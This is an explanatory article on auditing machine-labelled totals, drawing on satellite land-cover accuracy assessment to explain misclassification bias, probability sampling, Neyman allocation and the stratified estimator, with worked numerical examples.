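# Auditing totals produced by AI: what the accuracy assessment of satellite maps teaches

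## How a total is built from machine labels, and how it goes wrong

A land cover map records what covers the ground in each place: forest, crops, water, buildings. Most such maps now come from satellite images. Each image is a grid of pixels, each covering a patch of ground often ten to thirty metres across, and a program called a classifier gives every pixel a class. To get a country's forest area, one can then count the forest pixels and multiply by the area of one pixel. Researchers in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, call this pixel counting. The method is tempting with forest maps and with national crop maps such as the US Cropland Data Layer. Money and policy depend on the results. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) note in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a guide for map-makers, that the forest carbon claims countries make under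 the United Nations' REDD+ scheme rest on mapped estimates of forest extent and change.

Many totals about AI are now produced by adding up labels assigned by a machine. For example, a company might want to know how many of last month's chatbot conversations touched on self-harm. Its staff cannot read them all, so a program labels each one, often an LLM judge (a language model that labels or grades text). Each item that receives a label is a *unit*, whether it is a pixel, a conversation or a model's answer. A total of machine labels with no correction is a *counting estimate*. Remote sensing has dealt with counting estimates since at least the 1980s, and its branch called accuracy assessment studies how wrong they can be and what to do about it.

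### Too many units, and units too hard to judge

Nobody recounts such a total by hand, for two different reasons. One is the number of labels to check. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) maps coffee, oil palm, cocoa, fruit orchards and similar crops across 1.85 billion hectares in pixels ten metres wide, or about 185 billion pixels. A person with a sharp enough aerial photograph can identify many of them at a glance, but at ten seconds a pixel, checking them all would take one person almost 59,000 years of nonstop work.

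The other reason is difficulty. A reviewer with a whole week to check one long proof, or one change to unfamiliar code, may still be unable to tell whether it is sound. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous language-model systems, notes both that an agent may work faster than a person can review and that it may work outside the reviewer's expertise.

AI safety researchers group both under *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output exceeds what people can check, in volume or in difficulty. The emphasis has shifted over the years, as two definitions compared in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) show. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training, which is largely about volume. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues focused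 on systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", which is about difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will overwhelm people long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow, and they cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes three quarters or more of their new code. The order may well differ between fields. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, but map-makers have always had large volumes to check.

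This distinction limits what auditors can borrow from remote sensing. Checking a few hundred well-chosen units instead of a million makes the volume manageable, but it doesn't help with units the checker cannot judge.

### The error matrix

Imagine that somebody had checked every unit after all. Take 1,000,000 units, of which 10,000 truly belong to the class of interest; call those positive. They could be pixels of coffee or conversations about self-harm. A machine labels all of them. It finds 90% of the positives, and it correctly leaves out 99% of everything else. Crossing the machine's labels with the true ones gives this table:

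| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine label positive | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Machine label negative | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

This is an *error matrix*, called a confusion matrix in machine learning. The rows hold the *machine labels*, and the columns hold the *reference labels*, which come from a more careful and expensive check, such as a field visit or an expert's reading of a detailed photograph. The auditor treats the reference labels as correct.

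Two cells hold the mistakes. The 9,900 units that the machine wrongly put in the class are *commission errors*, or false positives. The 1,000 that it wrongly left out are *omission errors*, or false negatives. With several classes, one wrong label is both kinds of error at once. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, the current protocol of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work. For example, a maize field labelled "wheat" is an omission error for maize and a commission error for wheat.

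Remote sensing specialists name the measures for these two kinds of error after the people who care about them. Someone using the map wants to know whether a spot marked "coffee" really has coffee growing on it. *User's accuracy* is the share of units labelled as the class that truly belong to it, here 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6%. The map's producer wants to know how much of the coffee on the ground made it onto the map. *Producer's accuracy* is the share of true members of the class that the machine labels correctly, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers call user's accuracy precision and producer's accuracy recall or sensitivity. A third measure, *specificity*, is the share of units outside the class that the machine correctly leaves out, here 99%.

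Overall accuracy, the share of all units with the right label, is the most widely reported figure and the least useful for a rare class. The machine in the table labels 989,100 of a million units correctly, or 98.9%. A machine that labelled every unit negative would be right on 99.0%, but it would report a total of zero. Tyukavina and colleagues likewise warn that where 5% of the land has changed, a map that shows no change anywhere is 95% accurate.

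### Misclassification bias

A count comes out right only if the commission errors and the omission errors are equal in number. In the example the machine adds 9,900 units that do not belong and drops 1,000 that do, so it counts 18,900 where the truth is 10,000. The gap of 8,900 is *misclassification bias*. Written in shares of all units, the rule behind it is:

**counted share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

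The first term is the part of the class that the machine finds, and the second is the part of everything else that it wrongly adds. In the example, the first is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090 and the second is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, for a total of 0.0189. The false positives outnumber the true ones even with a specificity of 99%, because the remaining 1% applies to the 990,000 units outside the class.

The same machine does much better, or much worse, when the class is more or less common. Keep sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 99%, and vary only how many of the million units are truly positive:

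| Truly positive | Counted | Error in the count | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | no true total to compare | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | +989% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 18,900 | +89% | 47.6% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | −1% | 90.9% |
| 500,000 | 455,000 | −9% | 98.9% |

The machine still reports a total of 10,000 when no units are positive. The table also shows how precision measured on a test set can mislead. A developer who tests this machine on a set that is half positive will measure a precision of 98.9% and may quote it in good faith. The same machine's precision is below 48% on a population where one unit in a hundred is positive.

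Machine errors distort trends as well as levels. If the true number rises from 10,000 to 15,000, the count rises from 18,900 to 23,350, so an increase of 50% looks like one of 24%. Subtracting one count from the other removes most of the false positives, but the remaining difference is still too small. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for computer-generated drug candidates, shows that the true difference is multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.89 here. The derivation assumes that the machine errs at the same rates in both populations. If the error rates change between two dates, the apparent trend can be larger than the real one or go in the opposite direction.

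The size of the bias can also be read off the two accuracies that map-makers already publish. The count is the true positives plus the commission errors. The true total is the true positives plus the omission errors. Producer's accuracy divides the true positives by the true total, and user's accuracy divides them by the count, so in the ratio of the two the true positives cancel:

**counted total ÷ true total = producer's accuracy ÷ user's accuracy**

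The relative bias of a total is the machine's recall divided by its precision, minus one. In the example, this is 0.90 ÷ 0.476 − 1 = 0.89, an overcount of 89%. A total is therefore too high when recall exceeds precision, too low when precision exceeds recall, and correct when the two are equal, even if both are low.

### More units do not help

Random errors cancel out in a large enough data set, but bias does not. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from business statistics, in which a classifier reads company websites to identify the 10,000 webshops among 100,000 companies. The classifier misses only 1% of the webshops and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other companies, yet its expected count is 9,900 + 450 = 10,350, which is 3.5% too high. With ten million companies in the same proportions, the overcount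 would still be 3.5%. The percentage rises when webshops are rarer. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 companies were webshops, the same classifier would be expected to count 1,485, almost 50% too many.

A larger data set makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the machine's errors in the million-unit example are independent, chance moves the count of 18,900 by only about 100 in either direction (one standard deviation). A statistician who treated the labels as true would put a very narrow interval around a number nearly twice the right one. With a hundred million units, the interval would be ten times narrower relative to the count, but the count would still be nearly twice the right number.

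*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) reports an experiment that deliberately biased a map towards the label "maize" in steps. At each step, the experimenters computed the maize share and its confidence interval from 100,000 map points alone. The estimates rose with the added bias, while the intervals stayed narrow and generally missed the true share of 0.35. Overall accuracy fell linearly as the bias increased, but a map could still have high overall accuracy and give a biased share.

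### When a worse machine gives a better total

A total depends only on the balance of errors, so a poor classifier can give a more accurate total than a good one. Suppose a second machine finds only 4,000 of the 10,000 positives in the example and wrongly adds 6,000 other units. It makes 12,000 mistakes, compared with 10,900 for the first machine, and its user's accuracy and producer's accuracy are both 40%. It is plainly worse at picking out individual units, but its count is exactly 10,000 because the 6,000 units it wrongly adds offset the 6,000 positives it misses.

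Something close to this happened in a European Commission project called MARS, which classified crops in pilot regions between 1988 and 1993. Gallego's *Review of the Main Remote Sensing Methods for Crop Area Estimates* lists the project's average accuracies. For rice, user's accuracy was 89%, the best of any crop or land cover on the list, but producer's accuracy was 56%. The ratio of producer's to user's accuracy implies a count more than a third too low, so rice had one of the least reliable totals despite having the most reliable pixels. For wheat, the figures were a mediocre 61% and 66%, which implies a count about 8% too high. These are averages over several regions, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

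A lucky balance between errors is lost when the true share of positives changes. Meertens and colleagues show that, for a classifier with fixed, non-zero error rates, the errors cancel at exactly one true share, which is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For the first machine that share is 1 in 11, or about 91,000 units in the million. For the second it is 1 in 100, which is why it does so well in the example. If the number of positives doubles to 20,000, the second machine counts about 13,900, an undercount of 30%. Its output alone would not reveal the error, which defeats the purpose of a monitoring system, since it is meant to detect changes in the true number.

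For the same reason, better classification does not automatically bring better totals. Machine learning research mostly tries to reduce mistakes on individual cases. Meertens and colleagues observe that the accuracy of the sums has received relatively little study, and that guarding against common faults such as overfitting (a model learning the quirks of its training data) need not reduce the bias in a sum. Halving all errors halves the gap between the count and the true total, but halving only the first machine's omission errors would widen its gap from 8,900 to 9,400.

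### An undercount: tree crops in South America

In the formula, even a small false positive rate tends to inflate the total for a rare class, because it applies to so many units outside the class. Real classifiers often undercount rare classes instead. Developers can set a classifier to label a pixel as the rare class only on strong evidence, and it then misses much of that class.

The South American tree crop map is an example of this. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on a year of radar and optical images, then checked the finished map against 3,861 sampled points, which people labelled from very detailed satellite photographs. They computed corrected areas for the four countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land. Overall accuracy was 99.6%, user's accuracy 83% and producer's accuracy 66%. The mapped area in these countries was 7.87 million hectares, and the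 corrected area was 9.91 million, or 1.26 times as large. Dividing user's accuracy by producer's accuracy (83 ÷ 66) gives about the same factor.

| Country | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy | Mapped (million ha) | Corrected (million ha) | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 90% | 62% | 4.61 | 6.64 | −31% |
| Colombia | 70% | 79% | 1.56 | 1.39 | +12% |
| Ecuador | 73% | 67% | 0.83 | 0.92 | −9% |
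| Chile | 76% | 68% | 0.87 | 0.97 | −10% |
| All four | 83% | 66% | 7.87 | 9.91 | −21% |

The same map undercounts tree crops in Brazil by almost a third and overcounts them in Colombia. The bias therefore depends on both the model and the place, and a correction worked out for a continent can be badly wrong for a country. This casts some doubt on the last step of the calculation. For the remaining countries, where tree crops are rarer still, Jiang and colleagues judged a direct correction too unstable and multiplied the mapped area by the same factor of 1.26, which brought the continental total to 10.99 million hectares. But if the model's error rates were the same in these countries, the rarity of tree crops would make the mapped area larger relative to the true area, so the right factor would be smaller than 1.26 and perhaps below one. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment is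 most reliable for the major producers.

The corrected figure has a margin of ±2.08 million hectares, and the uncorrected figure of 7.87 million is just above the lower limit of that range. The evidence best supports an undercount, but the size of the undercount is quite uncertain.

The ordinary machine-learning test would have suggested a much smaller undercount than the 21% found by checking the map itself. On images held back from training, the model scored 92.1% precision and 87.0% recall, and the ratio of recall to precision implies an undercount of about 6%. The gap is probably due in part to the test images, which came from a collection to which the developers had deliberately added known tree crop sites. Sialelli and colleagues argue that strong test scores cannot replace an independent check of the finished map, because a held-out test set is typically not a random sample of the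 mapped area and may not contain the landscapes, mix of classes or difficult cases that the map has to cover.

### Pixels that hold two things at once

Even a classifier that never confused one crop with another could produce a wrong area, because many pixels contain more than one class and no single label is right for them. These *mixed pixels* lie along the edges of fields, roads and woods.

A square field 300 metres on a side has the same area as 100 of the 30-metre pixels that Landsat satellites provide. But fields do not line up with satellite grids. If this one is shifted by half a pixel along both axes, it covers 81 pixels completely, 36 by half, and four corner pixels by a quarter. Its area is still 100 pixels, but a classifier that assigns the half-covered pixels to the crop will count 117, and one that assigns them to the surroundings will count 81.

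Relative errors are larger for smaller plots because more of their area is edge. For a plot 60 metres on a side, the true area is four pixels, and the two counts are five and one. Finer images reduce the error but don't remove it. With ten-metre pixels, the same plot has an area of 36 pixels, and the counts are 45 and 25. Plots of this size matter a lot in the tree crop map, where many smallholder plantations cover a fraction of a hectare. Over a whole landscape, the edge errors cancel if the classifier splits mixed pixels evenly between the classes. The errors add up if it favours one class, for example because its training data came mostly from the middles of large fields.

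Text has mixed units too, such as a conversation of forty messages in which one message breaks a rule. Somebody has to choose a convention for whether such a conversation counts toward the total, and apply it consistently.

### The rule against pixel counting

Specialists have long warned against the counting estimate. Carfagna and Gallego (2005), in *Using Remote Sensing for Agricultural Statistics*, advised against taking crop areas directly from classified images because the share of pixels classified as a given crop is "often strongly biased". Gallego adds that an image classification with errors of 20–30% can count as a good result. The bias in the area can be nearly as large as those errors, and a bias that large is generally unacceptable in an area statistic.

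In the 2025 CEOS protocol, Tyukavina and colleagues call the pixel count a naïve estimate. They recommend estimating the area of a class from a sample of reference labels, obtained independently of the map and by a more accurate method, and reporting it with a confidence interval. The previous CEOS guidelines, from 2006, did not cover area estimation. The new protocol also describes a map without an accuracy assessment as "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis", and asks map-makers to set aside at least 30% of a project's budget for the assessment.

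A classifier's confidence scores don't measure how accurate its labels are. They measure how strongly the model favors a label, or how closely repeated runs agree, and a model can produce the same wrong label on every run with a high score. Sialelli and colleagues cite WorldCereal, a global cropland mapping system whose makers publish a confidence value for every pixel and warn that it "does not reflect actual accuracy".

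The rule allows maps with unbalanced errors, since maps have uses other than totals. Police looking for illegal clearings are better served by a map with few false alarms, even if it misses many sites and so understates the area. Tyukavina and colleagues also accept that a map with small, balanced errors will give a fair total. But they set no level of accuracy above which counting is safe, and checking whether the errors balance requires a reference sample anyway.

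Analysts may also be tempted to adjust a classifier until its total looks right. Most classifiers have a threshold, and moving it changes the count. Gallego describes another part of the MARS project, which tried to estimate yearly changes in Europe's crop areas from satellite images of 60 sites, with no ground survey for the current year. Operators could shift the number of pixels in a class by 10 to 30%, and they knew what changes to expect from farm policy and national publications. When a comparison with ground surveys became possible in 1996, the changes estimated from the images at each site had almost no relation to the changes on the ground, with a squared correlation below 0.1 for most crops. For rapeseed and both kinds of wheat, the Europe-wide estimates were further from the official figures in October than they had been in April, before most of the images arrived. Gallego concludes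 that the analysts' prior beliefs influenced the results more than the images did.

Adjusting a threshold to match a sound area estimate is legitimate. Several teams have estimated an area from a reference sample and then chosen the version of their map whose pixel count matches the estimate, for forest loss in Indonesia and soybean in South America among others. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that such a map still contains errors. The errors cancel out over the whole region used for the matching, but a count for any smaller part of it can be as biased as before.

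## Drawing the sample: random selection and stratification

To correct a counting estimate, an auditor needs reference labels for some of the units, and the value of those labels depends on how the auditor picks the units. Remote sensing specialists recommend a *probability sample*, in which the auditor selects units at random and every unit has a known, nonzero probability of selection, called its *inclusion probability*. If the auditor draws 1,000 units from the million in the example and gives every unit the same chance, each has an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000.

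### Why a random draw is enough

If every unit has an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000, each sampled unit represents 1,000 units, so an auditor who finds 11 positives estimates a total of 11,000. The probabilities may differ between units as long as the auditor knows them. A positive unit with an inclusion probability of 1 in 50 appears in one sample out of 50 on average and counts as 50 when it does, so its average count over all possible samples is one. Negative units always count as zero, so the average estimate equals the true number of positives.

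That argument holds even if the machine's errors are frequent, concentrated in one region or all in the same direction. It relies only on the randomness of the auditor's draw, and the auditor knows the selection probabilities exactly. Statisticians call this *design-based inference*, because its validity comes from the design of the sample.

An estimate that is right on average can still be well off in a single sample. The standard error measures how far estimates typically fall from the truth, and the auditor can calculate it from the same sample. A poor classifier can make it larger. Suppose the machine in the example flagged 18,900 units at random, and an auditor who trusted it spent half of 1,000 checks on flagged units. The estimate would still be centred on 10,000, but its standard error would be about 4,370, compared with about 3,150 if the auditor ignored the machine and drew 1,000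 units at random from the whole population.

The main alternative is model-based inference, which assumes a statistical model of how the labels arise. It can use labels gathered in any way, but the quality of the answer depends on the model. Tyukavina and colleagues accept it as valid, though map-makers have seldom used it to assess accuracy. For AI systems, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, favour the design-based approach partly because systems and their users keep changing. A design-based audit of last month's conversations describes a fixed set, so later changes do not affect its result.

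### Keeping the probabilities known

The auditor needs a complete list of units, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame, to give every unit a chance of selection. Any unit missing from the list has an inclusion probability of zero. If a company's logs leave out deleted conversations, an audit of the logs covers only the conversations that remain.

An auditor who uses machine labels to guide the draw must also freeze those labels beforehand. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) explains that the groups and their sizes then remain a permanent part of the sample. If the developer later improves the map, the same reference labels can be used to assess the new version, but each keeps its weight from the original draw. The developer must not train the new version on those labels, or it will look more accurate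 on the sample than it is elsewhere. The same problem arises if the audited system can identify which units the auditor will check.

The most tempting mistake is to replace sampled units that are hard to assess. A field team finds that a sampled point lies across a flooded river and visits the next field instead, or a reviewer skips a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The sample then favours easy units, and nobody can work out the real inclusion probabilities. Some map-makers also drop or move points that are close together because they think neighbouring points are not independent. Tyukavina and colleagues advise against this because design-based inference doesn't assume independent observations, and moving or dropping points can make the inclusion probabilities impossible to recover.

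Auditors sometimes can't check a unit, for example because of cloud or danger. Olofsson and colleagues ask them to report what share of the sample they could not check and to judge how well the rest represents the whole. Even a small share matters for a rare class. If a reviewer cannot judge ten of 1,000 units drawn with equal chances, those ten represent 10,000 units, as many as the whole class in the example.

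### Four ways to draw

Simple random sampling gives every unit the same chance of selection and is the easiest design to analyse. The auditor can also enlarge or shrink the sample partway through, as long as units are added or removed at random.

In systematic sampling, the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes units at a fixed interval, such as every thousandth conversation or the points of a regular grid. This spreads the sample evenly and usually gives a somewhat smaller standard error. However, no unbiased formula for that error exists, and the available approximations tend to overstate it. The sample size is also hard to adjust, since halving the spacing of a grid, for example, quadruples the number of points. In rare cases, the interval may match a cycle in the machine's errors and distort the estimate.

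Cluster sampling draws whole groups, such as blocks of neighbouring pixels, and checks all or some of the units in each. It saves money when travel or buying images is the main expense. But neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the auditor learns less from each additional one. Olofsson and colleagues cite a finding by Gallego that, for estimating land cover in Europe, a block ten kilometres on a side provided no more information than 25 randomly chosen points. They recommend clusters only where the savings are substantial. An auditor who samples users and reads each one's whole history would face the same trade-off.

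Stratified sampling divides the population into groups called *strata* and draws separately from each. The guidelines recommend stratified random sampling for general use, mainly because it guarantees enough checks in a small but important class. The strata can be regions, but they are often based on the machine's own labels, with one stratum for flagged units (those the machine labelled positive) and another for the rest. Relying on the machine under audit in this way doesn't bias the estimate, because the auditor uses the labels only to set how many units to draw from each group. Bad labels do make the strata less useful.

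### Dividing the checks between strata

Suppose the auditor can afford 1,000 checks. *Equal allocation* puts 500 in each stratum, while *proportional allocation* follows the sizes of the strata and puts only 19 among the flagged units. The best division for estimating the total comes from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman set out in 1934, and the reason for it is visible in the formula for the error:

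**(standard error of the total)² = sum over strata of (stratum size × standard deviation)² ÷ checks in the stratum**

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of positives in the stratum. It is largest when p is one half and falls to zero when all the units have the same label. Among the 18,900 flagged units, p is 47.6% and the standard deviation is 0.499. Among the 981,100 unflagged units, p is about 0.1% and the standard deviation is 0.032. Multiplying each standard deviation by its stratum size gives about 9,440 for the flagged units and 31,300 for the unflagged units. The unflagged units are nearly all negative, but there are so many of them that they contribute most of the uncertainty.

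With 500 checks in each stratum, checking one more unflagged unit reduces the squared error about eleven times as much as checking one more flagged unit. The auditor should therefore move checks to the unflagged stratum until an extra check would reduce the squared error equally in both. This happens when the number of checks in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. Here it gives about 230 flagged and 770 unflagged units.

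| Design with 1,000 checks | Flagged units checked | Standard error of the total | Standard error of user's accuracy | Checks needed to bring the error of the total to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 19 | 3,150 | about 11 points | 9,900 |
| Stratified, proportional | 19 | 2,390 | about 11 points | 5,710 |
| Stratified, equal | 500 | 1,460 | 2.2 points | 2,140 |
| Stratified, Neyman | about 230 | 1,290 | 3.3 points | 1,660 |

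An estimate from the Neyman design would have a 95% margin of about ±2,500 around a true total of 10,000. That is still wide, but the uncorrected count was 8,900 too high. The margin describes the spread over many possible draws. The 770 unflagged checks will find fewer than one missed positive on average, so a single audit's estimate depends a lot on whether they find none, one or two.

Checking more flagged units would do little to improve the estimated total. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), a paper on electronic health records, describes a design in which reviewers check every patient an algorithm flags and a random sample of the others. This removes all sampling error from user's accuracy, and it makes sense when the algorithm flags few patients. In the million-unit example, reviewers would have to check 18,900 flagged units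 instead of 230. If they checked the same number of unflagged units as before, the standard error of the total would only fall from 1,290 to about 1,130.

### Working out the number of checks

The last column of the table comes from turning the formula around. For Neyman allocation it becomes:

**checks needed = (sum over strata of stratum share × standard deviation)² ÷ (target standard error)²**

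The stratum share and the target standard error are both expressed as fractions of all units. A standard error of 1,000 in a million is 0.001, so the auditor needs 0.04075² ÷ 0.001², or about 1,660 checks. For a simple random sample, the numerator is p(1 − p), where p is the share of positives in the whole population, and the auditor needs 9,900 checks.

Neither formula includes the population size, so 1,660 checks would give the same relative precision for a hundred million units with the same shares, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Tyukavina and colleagues treat asking what percentage to sample as a common misconception.

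To use Neyman's rule, auditors need the share of positives in each stratum before they have measured it. They can guess from experience or run a small pilot. Tyukavina and colleagues give an example on forest loss in Nepal, with six strata and a pilot of 100 pixels in each. From the pilot, they estimated forest loss at 2.9% of the country, with a standard error about a fifth as large as the estimate. To reduce that to a tenth, they needed 1,366 pixels by the formula. Only about 73 of them belonged in the stratum mapped as loss. The largest allocation, 571, went to land mapped as stable non-forest. Only one of the 100 pilot pixels there showed loss, but that stratum covers 46% of Nepal.

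The pilot found no loss in the stratum of undisturbed forest, so the rule allocated no checks there. Without the pilot, the whole stratum would have had an inclusion probability of zero. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore replace a share of zero with a small assumed share.

Moderate mistakes in the guesses increase the standard error only slightly. If the auditor in the million-unit example thought that 0.5% of unflagged units were positive, five times the true share, the rule would assign 120 checks to the flagged units instead of 230. The standard error would rise from 1,290 to about 1,360.

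### Why one allocation cannot suit every purpose

User's accuracy depends only on the flagged units, so an auditor interested in that alone would use all 1,000 checks on them and learn nothing about how many positives the machine had missed. Of the two stratified compromises, equal allocation is better for estimating user's accuracy and Neyman allocation is better for estimating the total, as the table shows. Stehman (2012) reached the same conclusion for maps that separate change from no change in *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling*.

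Olofsson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an invented map that shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation and a budget of about 640 checks. Dividing the checks equally among four strata gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points for the user's accuracy of deforestation and 4,035 hectares for its area. Dividing them in proportion to the size of each stratum gives standard errors of 13.2 points and 3,600 hectares. They choose to put 75 checks in each of the two rare classes and divide the rest between the other strata in proportion to their size, which gives 5.3 points and 3,138 hectares. They generally advise putting 50 to 100 checks in each rare class.

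Equal allocation can also be the worst choice. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of a language model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy, which was 80.5%. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. Most answers fell into a few large confidence groups, so equal allocation used many of the checks on groups that hardly affected the result. All three methods gave estimates with almost no bias, even though stated confidence was a poor guide to the chance of being right across the models tested.

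The gain from Neyman allocation over proportional allocation also depends on the machine. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tests this on job postings labelled by a language model, using 30% of the checks as a pilot. Neyman allocation cut the variance (the squared standard error) of one corrected estimate by 21 to 42% with the language model's labels alone, and by 6 to 19% after an additional rule had improved them. A weak machine leaves more errors in strata that proportional allocation under-samples.

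### Paying for the checks

Reference labels are expensive, so CEOS advises reserving at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for accuracy assessment. Tyukavina and colleagues want map-makers to plan this work before starting the map and to budget for it separately from training data. Under the 2006 guidelines, accuracy assessment was to take at least a third of a project's cost and effort.

These percentages are rules of thumb for mapping projects, and they may be far too low where machine labels are cheap. If a language model labels a million conversations for $1,000 and a careful human check costs $2, 1,660 checks cost $3,320, or about three quarters of the combined bill. The required precision is a better starting point than a percentage. Tyukavina and colleagues consider the quality of reference labels, and their independence from the map, more important than their number, so spending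 everything on more of them isn't wise.

### What happens with convenient labels

The easier alternative is to use existing labels. Sialelli and colleagues describe a growing number of maps released without adequate validation. They contrast two well-known products. The WorldCereal team checked its cropland layer against a probability sample, while the team behind a map of forest canopy height evaluated it on their own test set. Test sets for crop maps often consist of field labels from places that were easy to reach.

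Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured the effect of biased sampling in five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every declared parcel. They simulated six documented habits of field teams, such as staying near roads, avoiding steep or high ground, skipping small parcels and working only in a pilot area. In each run they drew 1,000 parcels according to one habit, trained a classifier to tell the region's main crop from all others, and tested it on labels held back from the same 1,000. They compared this score with the classifier's performance on 5,000 parcels drawn at random from the region.

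They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines user's and producer's accuracy into one score for each class, then averages those scores across classes. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table shows the average error in macro-F1, first for labels drawn at random and then for the most damaging habit in each region.

| Region | Most damaging habit | Random labels | Convenient labels, ordinary test | Convenient labels, block test | Convenient labels, reweighted |
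|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse, France | pilot area only | +0.005 | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.065 |
| Goriška, Slovenia | favouring large parcels | −0.005 | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.065 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône, France | pilot area only | −0.003 | +0.111 | +0.031 | +0.048 |
| Hérault, France | favouring large parcels | −0.008 | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.002 |
| Osnabrück, Germany | favouring large parcels | +0.009 | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.001 |

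The ordinary test measured performance to within 0.01 everywhere when the labels came from randomly chosen places, but overstated it by up to 0.19 in these runs when they came from places convenient for the field teams. A popular remedy, the block test, keeps training and test labels in separate five-kilometre squares so that the classifier can't score well just because test fields resemble neighbouring training fields. It barely helped in the three worst cases, because its test labels still came from the places the field teams preferred.

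Reweighting worked better. Zaytar and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish the labelled parcels from the region's parcels as a whole, and gave more weight to labels from under-sampled conditions. They combined these weights with prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that use the errors found in a labelled sample to correct an estimate made from machine labels. Most of the improvement came from the weights, but these were themselves estimates, and the 95% intervals contained the true score in only 89% of runs.

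Labels collected near roads or villages changed the score by 0.02 at most, presumably because the classifier did about as well on distant parcels. Zaytar and colleagues also chose regions where they expected large gaps, so their figures are towards the upper end of what these sampling habits produce. But a map-maker with only roadside labels cannot tell whether they distort the score in the region being mapped.

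Kenya, which has no register to provide the true values, is a more extreme case. One data set came from helmet-mounted cameras along roads. Cropland accounted for 68% of its labels but only 17% of the region, and every "non-crop" label was on a road. A classifier scored 0.93 on the ordinary test and 0.76 on the block test. Reweighting lowered the estimate to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The interval is wide because half of the total weight fell on eight of the 2,478 labels, which made the reweighted estimate about as precise as one from 20 equally weighted labels. Reweighting also cannot provide information about conditions that have no labels.

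Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't correct a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues used user-rated conversations with language models and drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear. As the samples grew, the bias in estimated satisfaction remained, and the 95% intervals contained the true value less often. Companies risk a similar bias when human reviewers see only the conversations that drew a complaint or triggered a filter.

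A sound audit can still use convenient labels. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026) proposes treating the labeled units as a fully checked stratum and drawing a random sample from the rest. The result is valid however the existing labels were collected, as long as they are accurate. But 5,000 existing labels would cover only 0.5% of a million units, so the auditor would need almost as many new checks as without them.

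## Estimators that correct the machine's total

Once the auditor has the reference labels, several estimators can turn them into a total. They differ in how they use the machine's output. The stratified estimator uses the machine labels only to group the units. The difference and regression estimators start from the machine's count and adjust it using the errors found in the sample. The Rogan-Gladen estimator adjusts the count using error rates that may come from earlier measurements on other data, so it can work without a new sample.

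### The stratified estimator

Take a single stratum from which the auditor has drawn some units at random. The share of positives among the checked units estimates the share in the whole stratum, and multiplying it by the stratum's size gives an estimated number of positives. Adding up the strata gives the total:

**estimated total = sum over strata of stratum size × share of checked units that are positive**

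Suppose the auditor in the million-unit example divides 1,000 checks by Neyman's rule and finds 110 positives among the 230 flagged units checked and one among the 770 unflagged units checked. The flagged stratum contributes 18,900 × 110 ÷ 230, or 9,039, and the unflagged stratum contributes 981,100 × 1 ÷ 770, or 1,274. Their sum gives an estimate of about 10,300, which is much closer to the true total of 10,000 than the machine's count of 18,900.

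The standard error takes a few more steps. A yes-or-no label drawn at random from a stratum with a share p of positives has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n checks divides that by n, and scaling the average up to the whole stratum multiplies it by the square of the stratum's size. The draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add. The auditor doesn't know p and substitutes the share found in the sample. Deviations from a sample's own average are slightly too small, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up for this:

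**(standard error of the total)² = sum over strata of (stratum size)² × p(1 − p) ÷ (checks in the stratum − 1)**

In the example, the standard error is 624 for the flagged stratum and 1,274 for the unflagged stratum. The standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1,420. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the auditor reports 10,300 ± 2,800.

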